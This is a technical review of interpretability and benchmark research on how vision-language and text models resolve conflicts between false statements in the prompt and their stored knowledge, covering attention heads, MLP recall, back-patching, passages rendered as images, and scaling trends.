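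Evidence from a picture seems harder to remove than evidence from a sentence. In GPT-2, changing two heads made the model ignore the false statement about half the time, whereas replacing 20 heads in a VLM with their averages left most answers based on the picture unchanged. This could be because the name of a false capital is a single word, while the colour of a strawberry is spread over many image tokens that many heads can access. But GPT-2 is small and old, and in Llama 3.1 8B support for the true answer came from many heads, so part of the difference may be between older and newer models.

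The memory heads may also work differently. GPT-2's two heads attend mainly to the false word in the prompt and lower its score. LLaVA-NeXT's memory heads attend mainly to text and give the image less than a third of their attention, so they are less likely to be lowering the score of the answer the image shows. Ortu and colleagues' test cannot confirm this, because it counts a head as favouring "moon" whether the head raises the score of "moon" or lowers the score of "sun".

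The strong asymmetry in VLMs is poor evidence that their mechanism differs from that of text models. Lietzow and colleagues present it as a difference from text, contrasting it with the roughly balanced results of Jin and colleagues. But Yu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues found text models easier to steer towards the prompt than towards memory, just as Golovanevsky and colleagues found VLMs easier to steer towards the picture. The asymmetry in VLMs also reversed in three of five models when the search for heads varied the picture.

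The heads that settle conflicts with pictures may not be the same ones that settle conflicts with text, even if they behave similarly. The studies of VLMs chose their heads using pictures and did not test whether heads chosen with false sentences would have the same effect on an altered picture in the same model. There is some reason to doubt that they would, because Yaniv Nikankin and co-authors, whom Ortu and colleagues cite, found that VLMs use largely separate sets of components for visual and textual tasks.

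## One fact asked about a name and about a photograph

Comparisons between text models and VLMs usually change several things at once, including the model, the facts and the form of the evidence. Paraselli and colleagues kept these the same. They gave VLMs a false written statement, such as one placing the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo, and asked the same question once with the entity's name and once with a picture of it. Most of the models answered from memory rather than from the statement more often when the question used the picture.

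The false statement is text in both versions. The picture only identifies the building or person in question, and an ordinary photograph of the Eiffel Tower doesn't contradict anything the model learned in training. The experiment therefore tests a context-memory conflict in text, with a picture in place of a name. It differs from the experiments with five-legged dogs and blue strawberries, where the picture itself contradicts what the model learned.

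### The benchmark and its filter

The benchmark has 37,970 pairs, each made up of an entity and a statement that contradicts a known fact about it. Of these, 2,856 are about a celebrity's occupation, birth year or nationality, 16,230 are about a building's country, completion year or architect, and 18,884 are about who made an artwork or where it is now.

Each prompt opens with a few short facts about the entity, one of them false. The entity follows, as a name or a picture, with a question such as "What is this person most famous for?" The prompt tells the model to use both the context and its own knowledge, so an answer from either source follows the instructions.

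For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs where the model could name the entity in the picture and then, without the false statement, answer correctly from both the name and the picture. This left 1,528 pairs (4.0%) for Gemma-3-12B and 1,088 (2.9%) for Ministral-3-8B. Most of the excluded pairs failed because the model could not name the entity. Gemma-3-12B could name the building in only 256 of the 5,410 pairs about a building's country. The results therefore apply to very famous entities, for which memory should be strongest.

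The filter is strict, but it makes the comparison fair. If a model answers the two versions of a question differently, the reason cannot be that it failed to recognise the picture or didn't know the fact.

### Where pictures draw more remembered answers

The table shows how often the smallest model tested in each of three families gave the remembered answer.

| Question | Gemma-3-12B, name | Gemma-3-12B, picture | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, name | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, picture | Ministral-3-8B, name | Ministral-3-8B, picture |
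|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity's occupation | 9.65% | 24.56% | 25.61% | 60.67% | 48.91% | 77.17% |
| Celebrity's nationality | 3.97% | 14.68% | 26.95% | 29.55% | 49.38% | 70.37% |
| Celebrity's birth year | 2.94% | 2.94% | 2.11% | 2.11% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Building's country | 2.23% | 83.04% | 21.81% | 34.80% | 88.76% | 98.88% |
| Building's completion year | 0.00% | 1.56% | 2.22% | 0.00% | 56.25% | 68.75% |
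| Building's architect | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 30.00% | 60.00% |
| Artwork's artist | 5.56% | 37.41% | 3.95% | 52.19% | 25.93% | 74.54% |
| Artwork's current location | 4.72% | 4.33% | 2.99% | 7.07% | 8.09% | 17.28% |

Gemma-3-12B had the largest gap, on building locations. It almost always accepted the false country when the question named the building, but rejected it more than four times out of five when the question used a photograph. The gap on building locations was much smaller in the other two models. Ministral-3-8B already answered from memory in 88.76% of cases when given the name, which left little room for an increase with the photograph.

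Other rows show no gap. All three models accepted nearly every false birth year, whether the question used a name or a photograph. Some of the other rows are based on very few cases. For example, the figures for architects in Ministral-3-8B come from only 10 pairs.

The study tested seven models on eight questions. Going by the confidence intervals, models gave remembered answers more often with pictures in 28 of the 56 comparisons and more often with names in three, while the other 25 showed no clear difference. Gemma-3-27B, a larger relative of the model with the widest gap, showed almost no gap. On average, pictures favour memory, but this doesn't hold for every model or every kind of fact.

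The gaps are widest for facts that are central to who or what the entity is, such as a celebrity's occupation. More of these pairs also passed the filter, so the models probably store these facts more firmly. Jia, Du and colleagues found a similar pattern with multiple-choice questions in *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*, the source of the original celebrity pairs. When given a false description together with a second photograph of the person, Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted 96% of the false birth years, 71% of the false nationalities and 5% of the false occupations.

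Jia and colleagues conclude that VLMs, unlike text models, rely more on memory than on outside evidence. Part of that result comes from questions where the text calls the Sydney Opera House the White House and the model has to name the building in the picture. A model that names it correctly is using the picture as well as its memory. On questions about facts alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the remembered answer in 50% of cases and the false one in 48%. When it answered in its own words, it gave the false answer in 62% of cases and the remembered one in 26%.

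### How recall escapes the false statement

To explain the gap, Paraselli and colleagues look at the first step of factual recall, in which MLP layers add stored facts at the entity's position. They argue that when the prompt contains the name, attention in the early layers brings information from the false statement to the name's tokens, and the MLP layers after that add less of the stored fact. A photograph's tokens take longer to represent the Eiffel Tower in a form that the model can match to the statement, and by then the MLP layers have already added "Paris".

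They tested this with three interventions in the models from the table, using the questions about occupations, countries and artists. The first was the ablation of MLP layers at the entity's tokens. They measured the effect with the margin

M = log P(remembered answer) − log P(answer in the statement)

which is positive when the model favours memory. The ablation lowered the margin much more for pictures than for names. The early layers mattered most in Gemma and Qwen, and layers 9 to 14 in Ministral.

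This shows that the remembered answer depends at least partly on processing at the picture's tokens, not only at the final position. It is weaker evidence that the ablated layers supply the stored fact. Those layers may also help the model recognise the building, and a model that no longer recognised it would probably give the only country mentioned in the prompt. The researchers' check for unrelated answers would not detect this problem, because the answer would still match the statement.

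The ablation also doesn't show why names depend less on these layers. The MLP layers may always contribute less for a name, so that attention can easily overwrite what they add, or they may contribute just as much until the false statement suppresses them.

The researchers blocked attention from the entity's tokens to the false statement in every layer from the first up to a chosen cutoff. The final position could still attend to the statement. The block shifted the model strongly towards the remembered answer when the entity was named, but made little difference when it was pictured. The picture's tokens had apparently taken little information from the statement even without the block.

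They then blocked the attention again, but held the MLP outputs at the entity's tokens at their values from the unblocked run. Most of the shift for names disappeared. If attention had overwritten the stored fact, blocking it would have helped memory even with the MLP outputs held fixed. The effect must therefore pass largely through the MLP layers, as the suppression account predicts. This intervention is the most informative of the three because the two explanations predict different results for it.

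However, the shift towards memory often peaked when the block reached the middle layers and shrank a little when the block extended further. Late attention to the statement may therefore sometimes help the remembered answer. Paraselli and colleagues suggest that the statement's mention of the entity also accumulates stored facts, which the entity's tokens can then pick up.

### Moving late image features to the first layer

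The third intervention, back-patching, tests whether timing is the problem. It takes vectors from a late layer and puts them into an early one during a second run, so that the model can process them again with all its layers. The method comes from *Hopping Too Late* (2024), a text-only study of questions that require a model to identify an unnamed entity and then recall a fact about it, such as "Who was the mother of the inventor of the transistor?" Models sometimes identify the entity only in layers that no longer hold the fact they need, and moving the late vector back often produces the right answer.

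Paraselli and colleagues ran each model on the picture without the false statement and saved the vectors at the image tokens from one layer in the second half of the network. They then put these vectors into the first layer of a run that included the statement. The share of remembered answers fell, and it came close to the rate for names when the vectors came from later layers. In Gemma, vectors from the middle of the network were enough.

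This result rules out the idea that a model's image vectors never become good enough for it to connect the picture with the written statement. It also counts against the idea that the models always favor memory when a prompt contains an image, because the patched prompt still contains one. In Gemma and Qwen, almost all answers were related to one of the two sources until the last layer. In Ministral, unrelated answers became more common from around layer 30, so the figures from its last layers are less reliable, though the gap had already narrowed at layer 29.

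The result is also somewhat puzzling. The saved vectors came from a run without a false statement, in which nothing suppressed the MLP layers, so by the researchers' account they should already contain "Paris" and carry it into the first layer. Yet the model answered "Paris" less often. Perhaps later layers cannot extract the fact from a vector that has gone through the network twice. Back-patching would then reduce remembered answers by damaging recall rather than by restoring suppression. Back-patching without a false statement would help test this, since the model should still answer "Paris" if its recall is intact.

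### When the statement refers to a picture

In a follow-up experiment, Paraselli and colleagues replaced the name in the false statement with a picture. For example, the model saw a photograph of Taylor Swift followed by "The person pictured is a novelist." The question again gave either her name or a picture. They used only the questions about celebrities' occupations and buildings' locations, because few artworks have several suitable photographs.

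The pattern largely reversed. All three models gave more remembered answers than before when the question used the name. Remembered answers became less common when the question used the same photograph as the statement, falling close to the original rate for names. The effect was weaker when the question used a different photograph of the same person or building.

The main result depends more on whether the statement and the question refer to the entity in the same form than on whether they use pictures. If pictures in themselves favoured memory, a second picture in the prompt would not make a model more willing to accept the false statement. A model can match a repeated name or a repeated photograph without knowing who the person is, because the tokens are the same both times. With two different photographs, it has to recognise the person in both, or at least see that they show the same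 person.

The follow-up also weakens another explanation, that the picture contains evidence for the remembered answer, as when a basketball player's jersey reveals the occupation. The jersey is just as visible when the photograph appears twice, yet the model then gives the remembered answer less often. The researchers had also repeated their three interventions separately for each kind of entity and found similar trends for buildings and artworks, where they expected visual clues to help less. However, a painting's style can point to its artist, and the follow-up did not include artworks.

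Repeating the MLP ablation under these conditions gave mixed support. In Gemma and Qwen, the early MLP layers now promoted the remembered answer for names, as they had earlier for pictures. In Ministral, ablation shifted answers towards the statement for both names and pictures, which suggests that neither form of the question fully suppressed the MLP layers.

Nobody has shown that this mismatch is specific to images. A text model could read that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo and then be asked about "the tower built for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris", or be given a less revealing description. Like a VLM shown a photograph, it would have to identify the tower before it could apply the statement. The late identification in *Hopping Too Late* suggests that a text model might also answer from memory more often when given a description instead of a name. If so, the gap between names and pictures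 would reflect the difference between direct and indirect references.

The weaker effect of a second photograph is more realistic for a retrieval system, because a user's photograph of a building will rarely be the same file as the one in the database. Adding a picture to each retrieved document may therefore help less than the result with identical photographs suggests.

### Slow recognition without a conflict

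The idea that VLMs recognise pictures late comes from studies of ordinary questions, with no false statement in the prompt. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) tested each model only on celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos it could identify. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of questions correctly when given the name and 27.6% when given the picture. For Qwen2-VL the difference was only 4.3 points. When asked for a person's spouse or parent, models often named the person in the picture, as if they had recognised the person but had not gone on to recall the fact.

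Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, found a wider gap, with 84.70% of answers correct from names and 42.05% from pictures. Their filter probably exaggerates the gap. They kept a question only if the model could answer it with the picture and the name together, and dropped questions the model could guess without either. This makes the model likely to succeed with the name alone, but not similarly likely to succeed with the picture alone. Paraselli and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a correct answer in both forms. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) uses the term "unrecallable fact" for a fact that a model gets wrong about an entity it recognises in a picture but gets right once the question includes the name.

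*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compares how well 14 VLMs recall facts from pictures with recall of the same facts from text. In most cases, the text questions went to the language model on which the VLM was built. Eleven of the 14 VLMs recalled fewer facts from pictures. LLaVA-MORE-8B answered 23% of questions correctly from pictures, while its language model answered 41% from text. Gemma-3-12B scored 40% with pictures and 40% with names.

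Venhoff and colleagues used a faster approximation of activation patching to find which layers mattered. Given a name, the language models relied on early layers at the entity's tokens and on middle to late layers at the final position. Given a picture, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B relied on the same two places. The three LLaVA models in this test relied only on the middle to late layers at the final position, which may be because recognition came too late for the early MLP layers to contribute.

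The researchers then took the early MLP outputs that a language model produced for the name and inserted them into the corresponding LLaVA model. On questions that the language model had answered correctly and LLaVA had not, this corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions. Back-patching corrected 13%. The early MLP outputs therefore seem to be part of what LLaVA lacks, although most of the failures remained.

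The counting experiments left open whether a picture can trigger the same kind of recall as a name, and these findings partly answer that question. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a picture apparently can, at least for facts about named entities, since recall uses similar layers in both cases. In the LLaVA models, recall from a picture takes a different route from recall from a name.

Paraselli and colleagues explain the behaviour of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B by late recognition. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Venhoff and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers to identify what a picture shows from a model's vectors. The classifiers did poorly until the middle or late layers in the LLaVA models, but did well from the earliest layers in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

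Both findings could be right, because they concern different kinds of recognition. The classifiers had to tell apart 50 ImageNet categories, which are general kinds of things, and that is easier than identifying one particular cathedral. A classifier can also detect information that the model's attention heads cannot yet match to a written name. "Late" recognition may therefore still come early enough for the MLP layers to recall a fact, but too late for the false statement to suppress those layers.

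If so, a false statement should override recall from a picture more often in LLaVA models. They recognise pictures even later, seemingly too late to use the early MLP layers, so their recall from pictures should be weaker. Paraselli and colleagues tested no LLaVA models, but their benchmark could be used to check this prediction.

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, give another reason to be careful about the word "late". They matched vectors at image tokens to the closest vectors in a large store taken from captions. Averaged over 15 VLMs and all the layers they examined, 68% of image tokens had an interpretable meaning by this method, compared with 24% under the logit lens. Even in the first layers, image tokens resembled words as they appear in the network's middle layers. Their examples are general content, such as a building with many storeys. A model may thus represent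 "building" from the start but need many more layers to reach the building's name.

### Different components for names and pictures

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, compared the components that VLMs use for the same task in text and in pictures. They studied five tasks, including counting, arithmetic and recalling facts about people and landmarks, in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. For the text and picture versions of each task, they found a circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and MLP neurons that reproduced more than 80% of the model's performance. The two circuits shared 18% of their components on average.

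They then divided each circuit into the part that reads the data (the name or picture), the part that reads the question and the part that produces the answer. The data parts had almost no components in common, while the question parts overlapped by 12% and the answer parts by 38%. The researchers then swapped parts between the two circuits. Swapping the question or answer parts made little difference to performance, although the two circuits used largely different components for them. Swapping the data parts reduced performance to the level of randomly chosen components.

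The text and picture versions of a task therefore differ more in which components they use than in what those components do. Text and pictures need different processing at first, but components that handle the question in one version can do the same job in the other. This makes it more plausible that attention heads chosen with false sentences would also work on altered pictures, but the evidence is indirect because none of the five tasks involved a conflict with memory.

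Nikankin and colleagues also found that back-patching, which moves image vectors from later layers to earlier ones, raised accuracy on pictures by 4.6 points on average and closed about 32% of the gap with text. They back-patched text prompts as a control, since any vector might benefit from more processing. The gains for text were smaller in about 79% of cases, so extra processing alone does not explain the whole benefit.

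For factual recall, though, back-patching raised accuracy by only 0.3 points in Qwen2-VL-7B, 1.8 in Gemma-3-12B and 2.4 in Pixtral-12B. In the LLaVA models it did no better than inserting MLP outputs at random positions. Yet Paraselli and colleagues used it to reduce the rate of remembered answers almost to the level for names. Matching a picture to a name already in the prompt may be easier than retrieving a new fact about it, and back-patching may help only with matching. The contrast also fits the less favourable reading, in which the model can't retrieve the stored fact from the patched vectors and is left with the written statement.

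### Retrieved text about a picture

In practice, the written statement is more often a retrieved document that corrects the model's memory. A user photographs a building and asks when it was finished, and the system finds an encyclopedia entry with the year. An, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Vision Language Models via Knowledge Conflict Mitigation*, developed a method called KCM that makes VLMs rely more on such text. It needs no training and adapts ideas that researchers had tried in text models, including changes to attention and the pruning of neurons:

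1. For each attention head, KCM divides the head's average attention to image tokens by its average attention to tokens in the document. If the result is above one, KCM reduces the head's attention to the image. If it is below one, KCM increases the head's attention to the document.
2. It switches off a random 30% of the neurons in the last MLP layer.
3. It takes the word scores computed at the document's own tokens and adds them to the scores at the final position, with more weight for nearby tokens.
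4. It runs the original model without the document and combines the two sets of scores. The less certain the model is without the document, the more weight the document gets.

LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 39.2% of multiple-choice questions correctly without a document and 65.5% with one that contained the right information. KCM raised accuracy with the document to 71.2%. The memorization ratio, which Longpre and colleagues introduced for text models, fell from 46.9% to 39.7%. KCM also did better than methods designed for text models on nearly every test, but the four VLMs in the study are small models from 2023.

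It is unclear how much of the gain comes from resolving conflicts. An and colleagues also tested the second-best document from their search, which was the right one for only 10.6% of questions. With these documents, KCM raised accuracy from 38.8% to 44.9%, a slightly larger gain than with perfect documents. A method that only made the model trust documents should help much less when most of them are wrong. Some of the benefit may come from combining two runs of the model.

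The evidence that the pruning removes stored knowledge is also weak. An and colleagues describe the neurons as holding coarse factual knowledge, but KCM picks them at random within the layer, and raising the share pruned from 10% to 90% made little difference. Paraselli and colleagues' experiments point to the early and middle MLP layers at the image tokens, whereas KCM prunes only the last layer.

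In KCM, a head that attends mainly to the image counts as "parametric", because the picture serves to trigger the model's memory of the building. Ortu and colleagues classify such heads the opposite way, because the pictures in their experiments contradict the model's memory. Both labels make sense in their own setting, but a method designed for one setting can do harm in the other. Given a picture of a five-legged dog and a retrieved article about dogs, KCM would weaken the heads that attend most to the picture, including any that carry information about the extra leg.

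The mechanism that Paraselli and colleagues describe has the same limit. It explains why a model fails to apply a written correction to something it sees, but the five-legged dog comes with no written correction. The same image tokens that trigger the memory also contain the evidence that contradicts it. Recognising the subject sooner would help a model connect a photograph to a document about it, but it might make the model more likely to miscount the dog's legs, because it would retrieve "four legs" before counting.

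## One passage supplied as text and as an image of the text

In the experiment by Paraselli and colleagues, the photographs were part of the question and the false statement was typed. Lee and colleagues, in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, instead typed every question and supplied the contradicting passage either as text or as an image of the same text, in black letters on a white background. Most of the 13 models followed the passage more often when it was an image, though in many the difference was small. If visual input by itself made models rely more on memory, they should have followed the image less often than the text.

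### Measuring the image-over-text gap

The passages came from ConflictQA and NQ-Swap. The closed-book filter kept a question only if the model chose the same multiple-choice option in all five tries. If that option was "none of the above", the model answered in its own words, and this became the remembered answer. The model then received a passage supporting a different answer. Some of these passages were true, because a model whose remembered answer was wrong received the correct passage.

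The filter removed most of ConflictQA. Of its 9,544 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 1,198 and GPT-4o kept 4,049.

With the passage in the prompt, the model gave three answers of one to five words each. F is the share of questions where all three matched the passage's answer, and the normalised image-over-text gap is

G = 100 × (F_image − F_text) / (F_image + F_text)

G runs from −100 to +100, and a positive value means the model followed the image more often than the typed passage. Suppose a model follows the typed passage on 20% of questions and the image on 30%. Its G is 100 × (30 − 20)/(30 + 20), or +20. A second model that follows the typed passage on 80% and the image on 90% has the same 10-point difference, but its G is 100 × 10/170, or about +5.9. A large G can therefore come from a model that seldom follows either form.

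### Results with a single passage

| Model | G on ConflictQA | G on NQ-Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +42.86 | +22.63 |
| GPT-5.4 | +15.29 | +3.80 |
| GPT-4o | +9.75 | −14.74 |
| Qwen3-Omni | +1.64 | +12.98 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | +1.54 | +6.74 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | +1.09 | +1.86 |
| OmniVinci | −1.81 | −2.87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +2.32 | +5.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +4.09 | +3.80 |
| InternVL3-38B | +0.46 | +8.53 |
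| InternVL3-8B | −1.27 | +3.44 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −5.34 | −9.75 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | −9.17 | −34.17 |

Nine models had a positive gap on each dataset, and eight had one on both. Six of the nine positive gaps on ConflictQA are below 5, small enough that some may be due to chance. Claude's gap there is much larger, as the published figures imply that it followed about 53% of the images but only 21% of the typed passages. LLaVA-v1.6-7B followed text more often on NQ-Swap, at about 57% compared with 28% for images. GPT-4o followed images more on one dataset and text more on the other, so a single model may have no fixed preference.

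Claude's 21% is surprisingly low, since its successor almost always followed a single false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's tests. Part of the difference probably comes from the filter, which keeps only firmly remembered facts, and from the strict scoring. A model that follows the typed passage in two runs out of three scores the same as one that never follows it, so some of the image advantage could come from steadier answers. The score also doesn't show whether a model that didn't follow the passage gave the remembered answer or a different one.

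Poor reading is unlikely to explain the results. Lee and colleagues had three models transcribe the images and compared the transcripts with the original passages, using a measure of word overlap on which 100 is a perfect match. All three scored above 98, including LLaVA-v1.6-7B, which followed images much less often than text. Being able to check reading this way is a big advantage over the pictures of five-legged dogs, where it is hard to show that a model has taken in the evidence.

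The way a model prepares an image affects its gap on NQ-Swap. When the researchers made Qwen2.5-VL-7B divide images into small square views, as LLaVA does, its gap fell from +9.71 to −37.23, close to LLaVA's own −34.92. Resizing LLaVA's images by Qwen's rule moved LLaVA's gap only to −30.91. But the transcription scores come from the unaltered models, so Qwen's gap may have fallen only because the altered model read the passages less well.

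### Why models might follow an image of text

Models usually do worse when text is given as an image. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on identical questions in both forms and found higher accuracy with text overall, even on questions the models had transcribed perfectly. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4% with text and 77.0% with images.

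Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, attribute most of this loss to reasoning. When given an image instead of text, most of the models they tested wrote answers between 8.6 and 85 times shorter and skipped the intermediate steps. But when the researchers turned passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, into images and left the instruction as text, accuracy rose by an average of 5.1 points across seven models. Screenshots of whole Wikipedia pages lowered accuracy in four of six models.

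The rendered SQuAD passages are the closest match to Lee and colleagues' set-up, since the model only has to find an answer in a short passage. A model that reasons less about an image may also be less likely to check it against what it knows. That would explain how images can lower accuracy on reasoning tasks and still override the model's memory. But it is a weak explanation for Lee and colleagues' results, because their prompt asked for a few words in both conditions, which left little room for written reasoning.

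### Two passages that disagree

Lee and colleagues also gave each model one passage as text and another as an image. Each passage supported a different false answer, and the model had the true answer in memory. They ran every pair twice, swapping which passage was the image, so that a more persuasive passage could not favour either form. The table gives G for both orders. Here G compares how often the model's answer came from the image with how often it came from the text in the same prompt.

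| Model | ConflictQA, image first | ConflictQA, text first | NQ-Swap, image first | NQ-Swap, text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +79.41 | +84.62 | +4.26 | +19.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | +1.80 | +63.37 | +4.38 | +6.92 |
| GPT-4o | +4.40 | −19.05 | +6.89 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3-Omni | −38.24 | +79.25 | −55.51 | +10.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | −42.64 | +43.77 | −5.64 | +33.50 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | +5.42 | +26.36 | −26.18 | −42.27 |
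| OmniVinci | −64.66 | +86.58 | +0.94 | −0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | −19.37 | +65.61 | −11.87 | +16.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −68.98 | +73.82 | +33.10 | +29.51 |
| InternVL3-38B | −21.32 | +84.87 | −40.04 | +42.92 |
| InternVL3-8B | −93.03 | +58.77 | −47.25 | +21.58 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −81.64 | −85.65 | −31.38 | −43.28 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | −95.45 | −94.86 | −78.76 | −75.67 |

Changing the order of the text and image reversed the preference of eight models on ConflictQA and six on NQ-Swap. The paper gives conflicting signs for one more model on each dataset, MiniCPM-o 2.6 on ConflictQA and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NQ-Swap, so each count could be one higher. In most reversals the model favoured whichever passage came last. Claude and GPT-5.4 favoured the image in both orders, and the LLaVA models always favoured the text.

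Averages can hide how unstable individual answers are. OmniVinci looks neutral on NQ-Swap, but reversing the order changed which passage it preferred in 34% of cases. Claude's score of +84.62 on ConflictQA is also less decisive than it looks, because it consistently followed one passage or the other in only about a third of cases.

The gaps are mostly larger on ConflictQA. Lee and colleagues suggest that form matters more when the passages have less in common. In NQ-Swap, 97.9% of the original and altered passages are identical once the answers are hidden, whereas the ConflictQA passages were written separately.

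Text models also sometimes favour later passages, as Xie and colleagues found with Llama 2 7B, so the order effect may have little to do with images. Lee and colleagues ran controls with two typed passages or two images, and the scores stayed within about 20 points of zero. This would suggest order matters mainly when one passage is typed and the other is an image, but they don't explain how they calculated an image-over-text gap when both passages had the same form.

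The position of the image alone probably explains little. Zhang (2026), in *Where the Image Sits*, varied the position of a single image in prompts that contained no conflict. Putting it at the end, after the question and the answer options, changed 41% of seven open models' decisions, but putting it just before the question changed only 4.2%. Lee and colleagues always put both passages before the question.

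Earlier work had found a general preference for text. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) paired ordinary pictures with false descriptions and concluded that VLMs have "blind faith in text". On general questions about photographs, LLaVA-NeXT-7B (also called LLaVA-v1.6-7B) followed the false text in 85.5% of the answers that matched either source, compared with 9.6% for Claude Sonnet. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* found a similar difference between model families, with LLaVA-v1.6 following the image in 9.2% of conflicts and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%. The effect of order is less consistent. Deng and colleagues found that Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, relied more on the text when it came first, the opposite of the usual pattern on ConflictQA.

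Whether models move away more from damaged text or from a damaged image can also depend on the task. Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, gave six open models an image of one arithmetic problem and the text of another, then damaged one of the two to make it harder to read. Five of the six moved away from damaged text more than from a damaged image. When a chart contradicted a written report, all six moved away from a damaged chart more than from a damaged report, and this held when the researchers replaced the charts with images of tables. But the report stated the relevant figure outright, while the model had to locate it in the chart or table, so the two sources were not equally easy to use.

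In retrieval systems, such conflicts can also produce answers that neither source supports. *When Image and Text Disagree* (Catapang, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-4B declined to answer in 31.7% of conflicts between image and text, and that Gemma-3n-E2B made up an answer in 51.9%. Lee and colleagues' gap leaves out both kinds of response.

### An image among retrieved documents

Lee and colleagues tested whether a passage's form still matters when nothing contradicts the model's memory. They took 170 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries, each with a passage that answers it. They supplied each passage as text or as an image, either alone or among nine irrelevant typed passages, and compared the model's answer with a reference answer.

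Models often neglect information in the middle of a long prompt, and supplying the useful passage as an image reduced this problem. With that passage in the middle, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6.59 points higher when it was an image. But that image was the only one in the prompt, so it may have helped by standing out. Giving the model ten images, or one image of an irrelevant passage, would test this. Colour had a similar effect in the experiment with two passages, where highlighting only the answer in the image changed the balance between image and text much more than colouring the whole passage.

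### The form of the evidence and the form of the question

These results may be compatible with the finding that photographs lead to more remembered answers, because Paraselli and colleagues changed the form of the question, while Lee and colleagues changed the form of the evidence. Both groups tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A photograph in the question more than doubled its share of remembered occupations, while an image of the passage made it slightly more likely to follow the evidence. The model therefore does not generally rely more on memory whenever a prompt contains an image. Jia and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from pictures of people and things, and it may not apply to scanned documents.

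The same distinction matters for the five-legged dog. Both that test and Lee and colleagues' experiment supply the evidence as an image, but the image of a passage states the answer in words, while a model shown the dog has to find and count the legs. The model's failure to do so is weak evidence that models give little weight to images in general.

When Paraselli and colleagues put a photograph into the false statement and asked about the person or building by name, models answered from memory more often. Lee and colleagues also combined visual evidence with a typed name, but most of their models answered from memory less often or showed little change, judging by the following rate. A mismatch between image and text therefore can't be enough to favour memory. The results probably differ because the image of a passage contains the name, so the model can match it to the question by reading,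 without recognising a face or a building.

The LLaVA models partly fit this explanation. Venhoff and colleagues found that they recognise pictures later than Qwen2.5-VL-7B does. If they are also slow to turn pictured words into a form they can match to typed ones, they should follow images of passages less often, and they do. A direct test would keep the false statement typed and replace the name in the question with an image of the words "Eiffel Tower". If recognition causes the delay, models should treat this image more like the typed name than like a photograph of the tower.

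## How model size changes each conflict

Among older text models, a false statement influences larger models less. In VLMs, the trend varies by model family and by test, partly because the models differ in much more than size.

### False statements and random words

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favour a word because it has just appeared in the prompt. They put a short text before an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is", and recorded how much this changed a word's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability:

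Δ = logit(word | text) − logit(word | no text)

They tested seven Cerebras-GPT models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters, then repeated the test on Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion. In both families, the pull of the text followed a power law

E(N) = a × N^b

where N is the number of parameters and a is a constant. If the exponent b is negative, the text has less pull on larger models, and if b is positive, it has more. Each doubling of the model multiplies the pull by 2^b, whatever the starting size.

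| Text before the question | Word measured | b, Cerebras-GPT | b, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Munich | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | Paris | −0.13 | −0.09 |
| "The water is warm." | warm | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| "Calculator." | Calculator | +0.22 | +0.16 |

With an exponent of −0.33, each doubling of model size reduces the pull of a false statement by about a fifth. The pull fell from 9.69 logits in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model to 2.30 in the largest. Logits are on an exponential scale, so the statement multiplied the odds of "Munich" relative to a word whose score didn't change by about 16,000 in the smallest model and about 10 in the largest. The pull of a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97 logits, so it multiplied the odds by about two in the smallest model and seven in the largest.

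Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at picking up and repeating patterns in the prompt and at filtering out content that conflicts with what they know. A random word has no content to filter, so only the copying affects the result. The researchers did not look inside the models, so this remains an interpretation of behaviour. But larger models can't simply have smaller score changes overall, because random words would then have less effect too.

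Stronger memory may not account for the whole decline either. The sentence about the Eiffel Tower is true and doesn't contradict what the model learned in training, yet its pull toward "Paris" also weakened in larger models. In the smallest model it raised "Paris" by 7.06 logits and the correct answer, "Berlin", by 1.35. In the largest it raised them by 3.90 and 3.34. Larger models seem better at discounting a sentence about Paris when the question is about Germany. A small model may likewise output "Munich" mainly because it repeats a sentence that begins with the same words, as Dotsinski and colleagues suspected of GPT-2.

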